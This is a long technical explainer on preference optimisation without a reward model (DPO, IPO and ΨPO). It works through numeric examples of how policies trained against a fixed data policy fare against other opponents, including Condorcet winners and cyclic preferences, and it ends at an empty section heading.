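# Preference optimisation without a reward model: how well its policies hold up against other policies

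## What is being optimised, and who is the opponent?

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of large language models. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text, collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, asks people which they prefer, and adjusts the model to write more like the responses they chose. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical pair. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other tells the student to say that he was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The label records that the first response was preferred.

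Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) train a model on pairs of responses compared by judges, without first building a separate model to score responses. In the basic setting, one fixed model wrote all the responses, and training produces a model whose responses the judges prefer to that model's. How the trained model compares with other models in use is a separate question, which needs a few definitions to state precisely.

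### Preferences, policies and win rates

A *policy* π is a language model seen as a probability distribution: π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The *preference function* P(y ≻ y' | x) is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers y to y' for that prompt. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), who introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define it this way, and so do Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. The randomness comes from the choice of person. A value of 0.8 can therefore mean that four people in five firmly prefer y, with nobody in doubt. Judges have to choose, so P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y), and a response set against itself scores one half. (The formulas below leave out x, since they hold prompt by prompt.)

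Averaging over the responses of one policy, say μ, gives a response's average score against that policy. Averaging over both sides gives the *win rate* of one policy against another:

P(y ≻ μ) = average of P(y ≻ y') over y' drawn from μ

P(π ≻ π') = average of P(y ≻ y') over y drawn from π and y' drawn from π'

A published win rate also averages over prompts, so a policy that wins 60% of the time overall may still lose on many prompts.

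Using made-up figures for the email example, suppose 80% of judges prefer the polite reply to the blunt one, and μ, the model that wrote the training pairs, gives each reply half the time. The polite reply's average score against μ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, because half the time it is compared with an identical reply, which counts as 0.5. The blunt reply scores 0.35. A policy that writes the polite reply 90% of the time has a win rate against μ of 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62.

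Developers rarely maximise this number alone. They subtract a cost for moving away from the model that training started from, the *reference policy* π_ref. The cost is a strength τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π‖π_ref), which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π concentrates on responses that π_ref seldom gives. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model among responses where the learned reward is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. With it, the *fixed-opponent objective* is

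maximise P(π ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π‖π_ref).

For the email example, with π_ref equal to μ, the numbers come out as follows.

| Share of polite replies | Win rate against μ | KL from π_ref | Objective at τ = 0.1 | Objective at τ = 0.5 | Win rate against an always-polite policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.368 | 0.583 | 0.436 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.693 | 0.581 | 0.303 | 0.50 |

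At τ = 0.1, the 90% policy does slightly better than the pure one. At τ = 0.5, both do worse than the untrained model, and the best policy is much closer to that model.

### What "no reward model" means

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from it, have people label the pairs, and fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a number r(y). The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that y is preferred to y' is P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the average reward of the model's responses, minus the KL penalty. This last phase keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the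 reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption that requires more than a consistent ranking of responses. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath (2025), *Preference learning made easy*, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, so Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C with probability of about 0.778. If a population of judges picks A over C 65% of the time instead, its ranking is still consistent, but its preferences violate Bradley–Terry.

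DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward network. For any reward function, the best policy under the KL penalty has a known form, and Rafailov and colleagues inverted that relation to express the reward in terms of the policy. They put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the labelled pairs, much as one would train a classifier, with no sampling from the model during training. The policy still implies a reward, which is the penalty strength times the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), up to a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

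IPO also drops the Bradley–Terry model. It optimises the fixed-opponent objective above, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF could optimise the same objective with P(y ≻ μ) as the reward. Under IPO, μ is a source of data and also part of the definition of a good response, which is one that does well against μ.

### Two fixed policies, and a muddle of symbols

The data policy μ generated the responses that people compared, so it is the opponent. The reference policy π_ref is the starting model and enters only through the penalty. In the basic DPO recipe, the two are the same because the developer samples both responses in each pair from π_ref. They differ when a developer reuses a public dataset and can't access the model that generated it. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues train a model on the dataset's preferred responses and use it in place of π_ref. This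 model leans towards the preferred responses, whereas μ generated both the preferred and the rejected ones.

Notation and terminology vary across the original papers. Munos and colleagues write μ for the reference policy and π' for the opponent. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use μ for the data policy, but in one sentence they describe the compared responses as draws from "the reference policy". Rafailov and colleagues call the penalty strength β rather than τ. Zhang and Ranganath call the opponent the "anchor", a word other researchers might well use for π_ref. Below, μ always means the data policy.

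### Opponents, best responses and the worst case

An *opponent* of π is any policy π' whose responses judges compare with π's on the same prompts, under the same preference function. Zhang and Ranganath set two conditions for a score based only on preference data. When each side has only one possible response, the score must rise with the probability that judges prefer the model's response. The score must also weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only win rates against some chosen opponent meet both conditions, allowing for an increasing rescaling of the preference probabilities. Average reward qualifies only with an extra assumption such as Bradley–Terry. Any evaluation by preference therefore depends on the choice of opponent, and a win rate reported without a named opponent is incomplete.

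A *best response* to π is an opponent that beats π as often as possible. It need not be subtle. The opponent's win rate is an average over its own responses, so no mixture of responses does better than the best one in it. If the opponent may be any policy at all, it can simply give, for each prompt, the single response with the highest P(y ≻ π). The *worst-case win rate* of π over a set Π of opponents, and its *exploitability*, are

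w(π) = the minimum of P(π ≻ π') over all π' in Π

exploitability of π = ½ − w(π)

If π belongs to Π, w(π) cannot exceed one half, because π ties with itself. The always-polite policy is the best response to all three policies in the table, so the last column gives w(π) for each. The 90% policy wins 62% of its comparisons with μ but only 47% with the always-polite policy, so its exploitability is 0.03. A policy with zero exploitability over all opponents is a Nash policy, which the game-theoretic methods are designed to find.

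The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures exploitability by the *duality gap*, which is the highest payoff any opponent can get against π minus the lowest payoff π can get against any opponent. With plain win rates as payoffs, the gap equals 1 − 2w(π), or twice the exploitability. The survey's own formula includes KL terms for both players, so this simple conversion does not apply to its values. The survey also considers only opponents with the same support as π_ref, meaning those that can give exactly the responses π_ref can give. A guarantee over this set does not cover an opponent that writes something π_ref never would.

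Strong opponents are easy to find. They include the next version of the same model and a competitor's model. The easiest to obtain is the model itself, with the same weights, sampled several times with the best answer kept. If a judge ranks all responses consistently and without ties, the best of n samples beats one further sample from the same model with probability n/(n + 1), because the single sample wins only when it is the best of all n + 1. That gives 80% at n = 4 and over 99% at n = 128. Disagreement among judges and mistakes in picking the best answer lower these figures.

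Finding the true best response requires a search over adversary policies, which *Back to Blackwell (2026)*, a paper on preferences over several criteria, describes as "infeasible at the scale of today's foundation models". Researchers instead test against whatever opponents they have. The lowest win rate against those opponents can only match or overstate the policy's true worst-case win rate, since an opponent that nobody has trained might beat it more often.

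### Other things that go by the name of robustness

Robustness to noisy labels means that training still works when some of the recorded preferences are wrong by accident. With poisoned data, someone has planted the wrong labels. Robustness to adversarial prompts concerns changes to the input. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train an attacker model that rewrites the user's query to draw out a bad answer. A competing policy, by contrast, answers the same prompt and does not change it.

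A policy that holds up against every rival under one preference function may not hold up if that function is mistaken. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty (2026)* reports tests on small artificial problems with three responses per prompt, where a policy's score is its worst case over all preference functions within a set distance of the nominal one. At a distance of 0.2, an algorithm that seeks the Nash policy for the nominal function levelled off about 0.032 below the best achievable score.

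### Does beating μ carry over to other opponents?

Suppose training has worked and π beats μ by a wide margin. Does π also win about half the time or more against policies that were not used in training?

A policy trained to beat one opponent can still lose to another. In a text-summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues trained a policy as a best response to the initial fine-tuned model, with a KL penalty towards that same model. The judge, the language model PaLM 2 Large, preferred this policy to the initial model in 94.3% of comparisons, but preferred an RLHF baseline to it in 85.2%. They did not tune their runs to rank methods against each other, and the RLHF baseline learned from a different kind of model, so the experiment does not establish how large the difference between opponents usually is.

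Cai and colleagues write that IPO "does not guarantee robustness against stronger competing policies", because it makes π a best response to a fixed μ chosen before training. This argument rests on the form of the objective and shows only that a guarantee is missing, which is weaker than demonstrating a failure. In the email example, training against μ without the penalty gives the always-polite policy, which no opponent beats. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy is polite about 95% of the time, and an always-polite rival beats it a little over 51% of the time. So with two possible replies and exactly known preferences, the penalty is the only source of loss. With three replies there can be another source, because preferences can be cyclic, in which case each reply loses to some other reply.

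## What policy does training against a fixed opponent produce?

The fixed-opponent objective has an exact closed-form solution, which multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's average score against the opponent μ. IPO trains the policy towards this solution directly. DPO minimises a different loss, but it usually ranks responses in the same order, even when the Bradley–Terry model does not hold.

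### A general objective and its solution

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive IPO from a broader objective that they call ΨPO, for Ψ-preference optimisation. Ψ is any function of a preference probability that never decreases as the probability rises. The objective is

maximise (average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) over y drawn from π and y' drawn from μ) − τ · KL(π‖π_ref).

If Ψ is the identity function, the first term is the win rate P(π ≻ μ), and the whole expression is the fixed-opponent objective. If Ψ is nonlinear, the first term is not a win rate. The logit, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), puts great weight on near-certain wins. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the objective as raising one from 0.5 to 0.91.

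To solve the problem for one prompt, collect everything that depends on the opponent into a single number per response:

g(y) = average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) over y' drawn from μ.

The objective is then the average, over y drawn from π, of g(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Now define a candidate policy

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives g(y) = τ log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

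τ log Z − τ · KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so π\* is the unique optimum.

In the email example, the average scores of the two replies differ by 0.3. With Ψ as the identity and τ = 0.1, the solution multiplies the odds of a polite reply by exp(0.3/0.1), about 20, which gives the 95% share mentioned earlier. At τ = 0.5, the factor is 1.8 and the share is 65%. As τ falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest g(y) among those π_ref can give. A response with zero probability under π_ref stays at zero for every τ, however much judges would like it.

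### How IPO learns average scores from single labels

With Ψ as the identity, g(y) is the average score P(y ≻ μ). Write d(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the amount by which training has raised or lowered a response, on a log scale. The solution then requires, for every pair of responses,

d(y) − d(y') = (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ)) / τ.

Nobody observes the right-hand side. Each pair in the dataset usually has a single label, recording that some judge chose y_w over y_l. IPO minimises the following loss, averaged over those pairs:

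(d(y_w) − d(y_l) − 1/(2τ))².

IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, whether the chosen response was far better or only slightly better, but how strongly a response is preferred still shows up in how often the labels agree. If a share P(y ≻ y') of judges prefers y, the target for d(y) − d(y') is +1/(2τ) with that probability and −1/(2τ) otherwise, which averages to (P(y ≻ y') − ½)/τ. Because a squared loss fits averages, IPO with unlimited data brings the differences in d as close as possible to these averages.

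In general no set of values matches every pair. Setting the derivative with respect to d(y) to zero shows how the errors balance when y and y' are independent draws from μ:

average over y' of [d(y) − d(y')] = average over y' of [(P(y ≻ y') − ½)/τ].

The right-hand side is (P(y ≻ μ) − ½)/τ, and the left-hand side is d(y) minus a constant that is the same for every response. So d(y) equals P(y ≻ μ)/τ plus a constant, which is the ΨPO solution. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reach the same result by expanding the squares. They also prove that the loss has no other minimum if π_ref, μ and the candidate policies can all produce the same set of responses.

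IPO therefore ranks responses by their average score against μ. When μ is uniform, this is the Borda count from social choice theory (the mathematical study of voting), which scores each candidate by its average performance against all the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such a rule favours a response that is acceptable against many alternatives, even if another response beats it in a direct comparison. Polarising responses tend to rank low.

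The ranking is based on d(y), the change from π_ref, not on the final probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a model can therefore fit IPO's target perfectly and still give the rejected response more often. At τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5, which multiplies the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by about 150. If π_ref made the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, that increase would be too small to reverse their order.

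### Which pairs the derivation needs

The balancing step relied on drawing both responses in a pair independently from μ. Every response then faces the same mix of opponents, so average scores are comparable across responses. Otherwise, a response may score highly just because its opponents were weak.

In a made-up example with three replies, judges prefer A to B 99% of the time, C to A 70% of the time, and C to B 70% of the time. If μ gives each reply a third of the time, the average scores, counting a reply against itself as a tie, are 0.63 for C, 0.60 for A and 0.27 for B, so IPO puts C first. If the dataset contains only comparisons of A with B and of C with B, IPO can fit both gaps exactly, at 0.49/τ for A over B and 0.20/τ for C over B. It then puts A first, although judges prefer C to A 70% of the time. DPO would make the same mistake on the same data, and more comparisons of the same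 two pairs would not help.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove in general that the Bradley–Terry fit that DPO uses comes as close as it can to the true preference probabilities in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it, so a pair that is never compared has no weight.

In some preference data, the winners come from one generator and the losers independently from another, as when a developer labels a strong model's answers "preferred" and a weak model's answers "rejected". The Bradley–Terry model fits such data perfectly, whatever human judges think, and the score of a response y is log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the winners' and losers' generators give it. Training DPO on this data multiplies π_ref by a power of that ratio. This moves the policy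 towards responses typical of the strong model, which may be useful, but the score is not a win rate against any opponent.

Responses missing from μ cause a different problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, where π_ref gives all three equal probability and μ samples only the first two. Minimising the IPO loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the first two, but the third can have any probability from near zero to near one without changing the loss. The fixed-opponent objective still has a single best policy, but the data do not determine it. In a real training run, the probability of such a response depends on the starting point and on how the network generalises.

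Even with complete coverage and independent draws, the ranking depends on μ. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, construct a population of two equally common types of user who disagree sharply about responses 1 and 2. Overall, users are almost evenly split between the two, with response 2 very slightly ahead, but response 1 does better against a third response. Response 2 has the higher average score when the third response makes up 2% of the data, and response 1 does when it makes up 4%. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, and unlimited data would not remove the effect. The ranking is unstable partly because the first two responses are so close, but Shirali and colleagues also found the effect in survey data. They estimated preferences from a Pew Research Center question about electric vehicles, put to 5,101 people,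 and a moderate change in how often each answer served as the alternative changed which answer came first.

### DPO when Bradley–Terry holds, and when it does not

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that judges prefer y to y' are r(y) − r(y'). Averaged over y' drawn from μ, that is r(y) minus a constant, so ΨPO with the logit has the solution π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), rescaled to sum to one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this is also the policy that RLHF aims for and the one that minimises DPO's loss with unlimited data. Their proof needs the Bradley–Terry assumption, without which DPO does not always maximise average log-odds against μ.

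The Bradley–Terry assumption fails easily. Shirali and colleagues show that a population can violate it even when each person in the population follows the model, because averaging logistic curves does not give another logistic curve. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an exact test that adds up the log-odds, for any three responses, of the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Under Bradley–Terry the sum is always zero. For replies A, B and C above it is 4.6, so they also violate Bradley–Terry even though their ranking is consistent. A larger network does not remove this error, because the error comes from giving each response one score.

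To find what DPO does in such cases, write s(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for its implied reward. If both responses are independent draws from μ, the loss with unlimited data is

average over y and y' of −P(y ≻ y') · log σ(s(y) − s(y')).

Suppose the policy can set the probability of each response separately, a *tabular* policy. Each s(y) then appears in the loss both as the first response and as the second. Adding the two contributions gives the derivative with respect to s(y):

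μ(y) · average over y' of [σ(s(y) − s(y')) − P(y ≻ y')].

At a minimum this is zero for every response that μ gives, so

average over y' from μ of σ(s(y) − s(y')) = P(y ≻ μ).

The left-hand side is the win rate against μ that the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts for y. DPO therefore gets every response's average win rate right, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. In the three-reply example, the fitted model gives the exact average for each reply but is wrong about every pair. It predicts that A beats B 83% of the time (true rate 99%), that C beats A 54% of the time (true rate 70%) and that C beats B 86% of the time (true rate 70%).

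For a fixed set of scores, the left-hand side of this condition is the same increasing function of s(y) for every response, so a response with a higher average score must have a higher s(y). DPO's implied reward therefore orders responses exactly as IPO does, given independent pairs from μ, enough data and a finite minimum.

Several papers have published forms of this result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved it for reward models trained on uniformly drawn pairs. They were studying information that affects a judge's choice but isn't given to the model, such as who the judge is. Halpern and colleagues state it for any sampling distribution and extend it to the ratio of the trained policy to the starting one; they trace the underlying identity back to Ernst Zermelo. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that a reward fit with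 an added penalty on large scores is the unique solution of a set of equations in the observed average win rates. Shirali and colleagues prove the version for DPO and note that IPO takes the same quantity as its objective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already linked the reward-model results to DPO by proving that DPO and RLHF with a fitted Bradley–Terry reward have the same optimal policy, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true, as long as the fit has a finite minimum.

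The two methods space the values of d(y) differently. IPO makes d(y) a linear function of the average score. DPO's spacing has no known formula outside Bradley–Terry, but it can be computed numerically. The table gives the numerical solution for the three replies, with π_ref and μ both uniform and τ = 0.5.

| Reply | Average score against μ | IPO policy | DPO policy | ΨPO policy with the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
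| A | 0.60 | 39% | 41% | 80% |
| B | 0.27 | 20% | 2% | under 1% |
| C | 0.63 | 41% | 58% | 20% |

The last column shows how much the logit objective can differ from DPO. DPO and IPO both put C first, but the logit objective puts A first because A's near-unanimous win over B dominates its average of log-odds.

DPO also moves further from the reference than IPO at the same τ. When preferences are close to even, the logistic function has a slope of about ¼, so a given advantage in average score corresponds to a gap in implied reward about four times as large as in IPO. DPO at strength τ then behaves roughly like IPO at strength τ/4. Here the factor is closer to five, since IPO at τ = 0.1 gives A, B and C shares of 40%, 2% and 58%, almost the same as DPO at τ = 0.5. An experiment that runs both methods at the same τ is in effect comparing a weak penalty in DPO with a strong one in IPO.

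### What happens when every label agrees

The requirement of a finite minimum matters in practice because DPO's loss may not meet it. If judges always prefer y to y', so that P(y ≻ y') = 1, Bradley–Terry can represent this only with an infinite difference in reward. DPO's loss on the pair then keeps falling as the gap widens, and training pushes the probability of y' towards zero for every positive τ. The penalty strength changes only how fast this happens. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard this as DPO's main weakness and replaced the logit with a bounded Ψ to avoid it.

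With the identity, a response's score can rise by at most one, however decisively it wins. If μ gives two responses equally often and one always beats the other, their average scores are 0.75 and 0.25, and the optimal IPO policy gives the winner with probability σ(0.5/τ). That is 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1, and it approaches 50% as τ grows. A developer can use τ to control how far the policy moves from the reference towards always giving the winner, which DPO does not allow in this case.

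Unanimous samples are common, even though judges may rarely all agree. If 80% of judges prefer y and a dataset contains three labels for the pair, all three favour y about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With one label per pair, the sample is always unanimous. The problem is worse for language models because there are so many possible responses that most appear in the data only once. Some developers also replace several judges' votes with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this also changes the ranking rule, so that the fit orders responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win (the Copeland rule) instead of by average support.

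RLHF faces the same infinite rewards in principle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite so that the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although stopping training early can provide some of it.

IPO's protection also has limits. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO's loss holds the gap *within* a pair near 1/(2τ) but does not directly control how far either response moves from π_ref. Wills and colleagues note that under DPO, both responses in a pair can lose probability to responses outside it, even while the ratio between them moves in the right direction. When each response occurs in only one comparison, a tabular IPO policy fits the same gap to every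 pair, because there is no disagreement to average over. Recovering average scores then depends on the network generalising across similar responses, which the theorem does not cover.

### Tests on three and four responses

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked their argument on *bandit* problems, which have no prompt and only a few possible responses. They trained small tabular policies for 18,000 steps from a uniform reference and repeated each run ten times. In the first test, the dataset held three labels: a over b, b over c, and a over c. DPO put all its probability on a at every value of τ tested, while IPO stayed closer to uniform as τ increased, as the closed form predicts. Treating each label as a certain preference gives a, b and c average scores of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, so at τ = 1 IPO should choose them about 45%, 32% and 23% of the time.

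In the second test, where response c never wins, DPO reportedly drove c's probability to zero at every τ, whereas IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on τ. This result fits the theory but not the printed dataset, which contains one label for a over b, one for b over a, and none involving c. On that dataset, both losses are already at their minimum at the uniform starting policy, so neither method should change it. A misprint seems likely, since adding one comparison that c loses would produce the reported behaviour for DPO.

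The third test used four responses with known preference probabilities, including a cycle among the first three. Response 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. Response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.99 but loses to responses 3 and 4. The paper reports that at τ = 0.1, IPO preferred response 4 and DPO preferred response 1, and it attributes DPO's choice to the 0.99 probability. DPO's choice conflicts with the condition derived above. If every response is equally likely to appear on either side of a pair, the average scores are 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69, so DPO must rank response 4 first. Response 4 would also come first under average log-odds. Uneven sampling of the pairs, or a small set of sampled labels, could explain the published result. The result is therefore weak evidence that DPO and IPO rank responses differently, though the tests support the claim that DPO can ignore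 τ.

### Other losses on the same gap

DPO and IPO belong to a larger family of losses that depend on h = d(y_w) − d(y_l), the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. DPO's loss is −log σ(τh), and IPO's is (h − 1/(2τ))². SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) appears in *BPO* (2024) and *Cal-DPO* (2024) as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − τh), which stops widening the gap once h reaches 1/τ. (The earlier version that *RePO* (2025) describes, SLiC-HF, applies a margin to the policy's own log-probabilities and adds a separate regularisation term.) *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats all three as cases of one objective with a choice of convex function, and shows that the regularisation built into these losses differs from the KL penalty in RLHF.

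The average-score reading holds for DPO and IPO because the slopes of each loss at h and −h add up to a constant, so the condition for a minimum depends on preference probabilities only through their averages. The reading does not extend to SLiC's hinge loss, which lacks this property. With two responses, minimising the hinge loss gives a gap of 1/τ whether 55% or 95% of judges prefer the winner, so the result depends on which response has the majority but not on the size of that majority. *Cal-DPO* is right that SLiC, like IPO, does not need Bradley–Terry, but SLiC does not learn a response's win rate against μ.

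## Which opponents can beat such a policy, and which cannot?

An opponent can beat a policy trained against μ by concentrating on a response that beats the policy's favourite but has a lower average score. In the worst example below, the trained policy would win 98.5% of its comparisons with μ and none with the opponent. A policy that beats μ by a wide margin also does well against any policy close to μ, and against the best of a few samples from μ. If preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which the Bradley–Terry model implies, then as the KL penalty shrinks, the trained policy approaches one that no opponent beats.

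These results assume exact preferences and unlimited data, so every loss described here comes from the objective, not from sampling error or mistaken judges.

### A response that beats every other and still comes second

Suppose judges have new preferences over three replies, A, B and C. They prefer B to A 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and A to C every time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a population with these preferences, in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red (A) first, then green (C), then blue (B), and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. B is the first choice of three of the five people, and it is also the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others in a direct comparison.

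With μ uniform, the average scores are:

- A: (0.5 + 0.4 + 1)/3 = 0.633
- B: (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3 = 0.567
- C: (0 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3 = 0.300

Without a penalty, the fixed-opponent objective produces a policy that always gives A. This policy beats μ 63% of the time but loses to B 60% of the time. A's unanimous win over C raises its average by more than its narrow loss to B lowers it.

The penalty changes the size of the loss. The table uses the closed-form solution with π_ref uniform.

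| Penalty strength τ | Shares of A, B, C | Win rate against μ | Against always A | Against always B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 42%, 37%, 21% | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 49%, 38%, 13% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 65%, 33%, 2% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Towards 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

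As the penalty weakens, the win rate against μ rises with each row of the table. The worst-case win rate rises at first, because training removes C, and then falls as A replaces B. A developer who tracked only the win rate against μ would see steady improvement even after the worst-case win rate had started to fall.

At τ = 0.1, the exact policy is (0.646, 0.331, 0.023). It beats μ 60% of the time but beats B only 43% of the time, the same rate as the untrained model. Any policy's win rate against B here is 0.4 + 0.1 · π(B), so it depends only on how often the policy gives B. Training moved probability from C to A and left B's share almost unchanged.

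DPO ranks responses by average score, so it behaves the same way. At τ = 0.5, its policy gives A 63% of the time, B 34% and C 3%. The Bradley–Terry model it fits predicts that A beats B 58% of the time, but judges prefer B. A policy that always gave B would have a worst-case win rate of one half, so these preferences allow an unbeaten policy.

### The share of bad responses decides the winner

As in the example from Shirali and colleagues, the order of the top two depends on how often μ gives the third response. If μ gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, then A's average score minus B's is −0.1a − 0.1b + 0.4c, which equals 0.5c − 0.1 because the probabilities add up to one. A therefore ranks first only when C makes up more than 20% of the data.

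If a developer started from the uniform mix and discarded more than half of the C replies before collecting labels, B would rank first.

No fixed μ avoids the problem for all preferences. If B beats each of the others with probability ½ + δ (δ was 0.1 above), the same calculation puts A first whenever c is greater than 2δ. So for any μ that sometimes gives a third response, B can lose first place if its victories are narrow enough. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, for any sampling distribution, there are preferences with a Condorcet winner that IPO does not rank first.

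Chen and colleagues also prove a converse, that for any preferences with a Condorcet winner, some μ makes IPO rank it first. For example, μ can give the winner almost every time. The winner then scores about one half, because it is mostly compared with itself, and every other response scores below one half, because it loses to the winner. Finding such a μ without already knowing the winner is harder, and they leave that problem open. They argue that suitable distributions are plausible in practice, because people and well-trained models tend to write better responses more often than a uniform sampler would. The example partly supports this, since B ranks first as long as the data policy gives C less than 20% of the time.

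The rest of the ranking can depend more on μ. Chen and colleagues construct consistently ordered preferences for which a suitable μ can move the best response to any position except last. It can't come last because the average score of μ's own responses is always one half, and a response that beats all the others scores more than that. For some other consistent orders, no μ that covers all the responses makes IPO reproduce the whole order. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) treats this dependence on μ as a weakness of IPO and DPO, and proposes a training method whose ideal solution does not depend on μ.

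### How large the loss can be

The defeat can be much worse than 60–40. Suppose judges always prefer B to A, always prefer A to C, and prefer B to C 51% of the time. Suppose also that μ gives A 1% of the time, B 1% and C 98%. A's average score against μ is then 0.005 + 0 + 0.98 = 0.985, while B's is 0.515 and C's is 0.495. The unpenalised policy therefore always gives A. It beats μ 98.5% of the time but loses to B every time, even though the majority preferences contain no cycle and B beats both A and C.

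A penalty towards μ does not prevent this. At τ = 0.1, with π_ref equal to μ, the trained policy gives A 58% of the time, C 42% and B under 1%. Its win rate against μ is 78%, but its win rate against B is 21%, down from 49% before training. Making C an even weaker rival to B and a larger part of μ can bring the win rate against μ arbitrarily close to 100%, while the unpenalised policy's worst-case win rate stays at zero. A high win rate against μ therefore does not guarantee any minimum win rate against other opponents.

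Anyone who prefers B to A and A to C, and ranks consistently, must also prefer B to C. But under these preferences 49% of the choices between B and C go to C, so the judges who make them have circular preferences. The same result can occur when every judge ranks consistently. Suppose 98% of judges rank the replies B, A, C and the other 2% rank them A, C, B. With the same μ, A scores 0.985 and B scores 0.975, so the unpenalised policy again always gives A, and now loses to B in 98% of comparisons.

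A moderate penalty helps much more in this second population. Because the two scores differ by only 0.01, the penalty strength must be well below 0.01 before the policy gives A far more often than B. At τ = 0.1 the policy gives A and B nearly equally often, at 38% and 35%, and its win rate against B is 19%, up from 2% for μ. The same objective can therefore make a policy weaker or stronger against the same rival, depending on the gap between the average scores.

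### Cyclic preferences

In both examples, a better choice of μ would have put B first and left opponents no weakness to exploit. But if preferences form a cycle, every response in it loses to another. For example, judges might prefer paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors, each 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues use a general version of this case that allows any winning margin.

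If the data policy μ gives rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, paper has the highest average score against it, at 0.55. The unpenalised policy therefore always gives paper, and loses to scissors 70–30. The worst case for μ is a 55–45 loss to paper. Training raises the win rate against μ from 50% to 55%, but lowers the worst-case win rate from 45% to 30%.

With a uniform μ, rock, paper and scissors each have an average score of one half, so IPO returns π_ref unchanged for every τ. If π_ref is also uniform, no policy beats the result, but only because training started there. If π_ref favours rock, the trained policy does too, and paper still beats it.

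Such cycles can arise even when every judge is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each by two votes to one. How often this happens in real preference data has to be measured.

### The guarantee against μ itself

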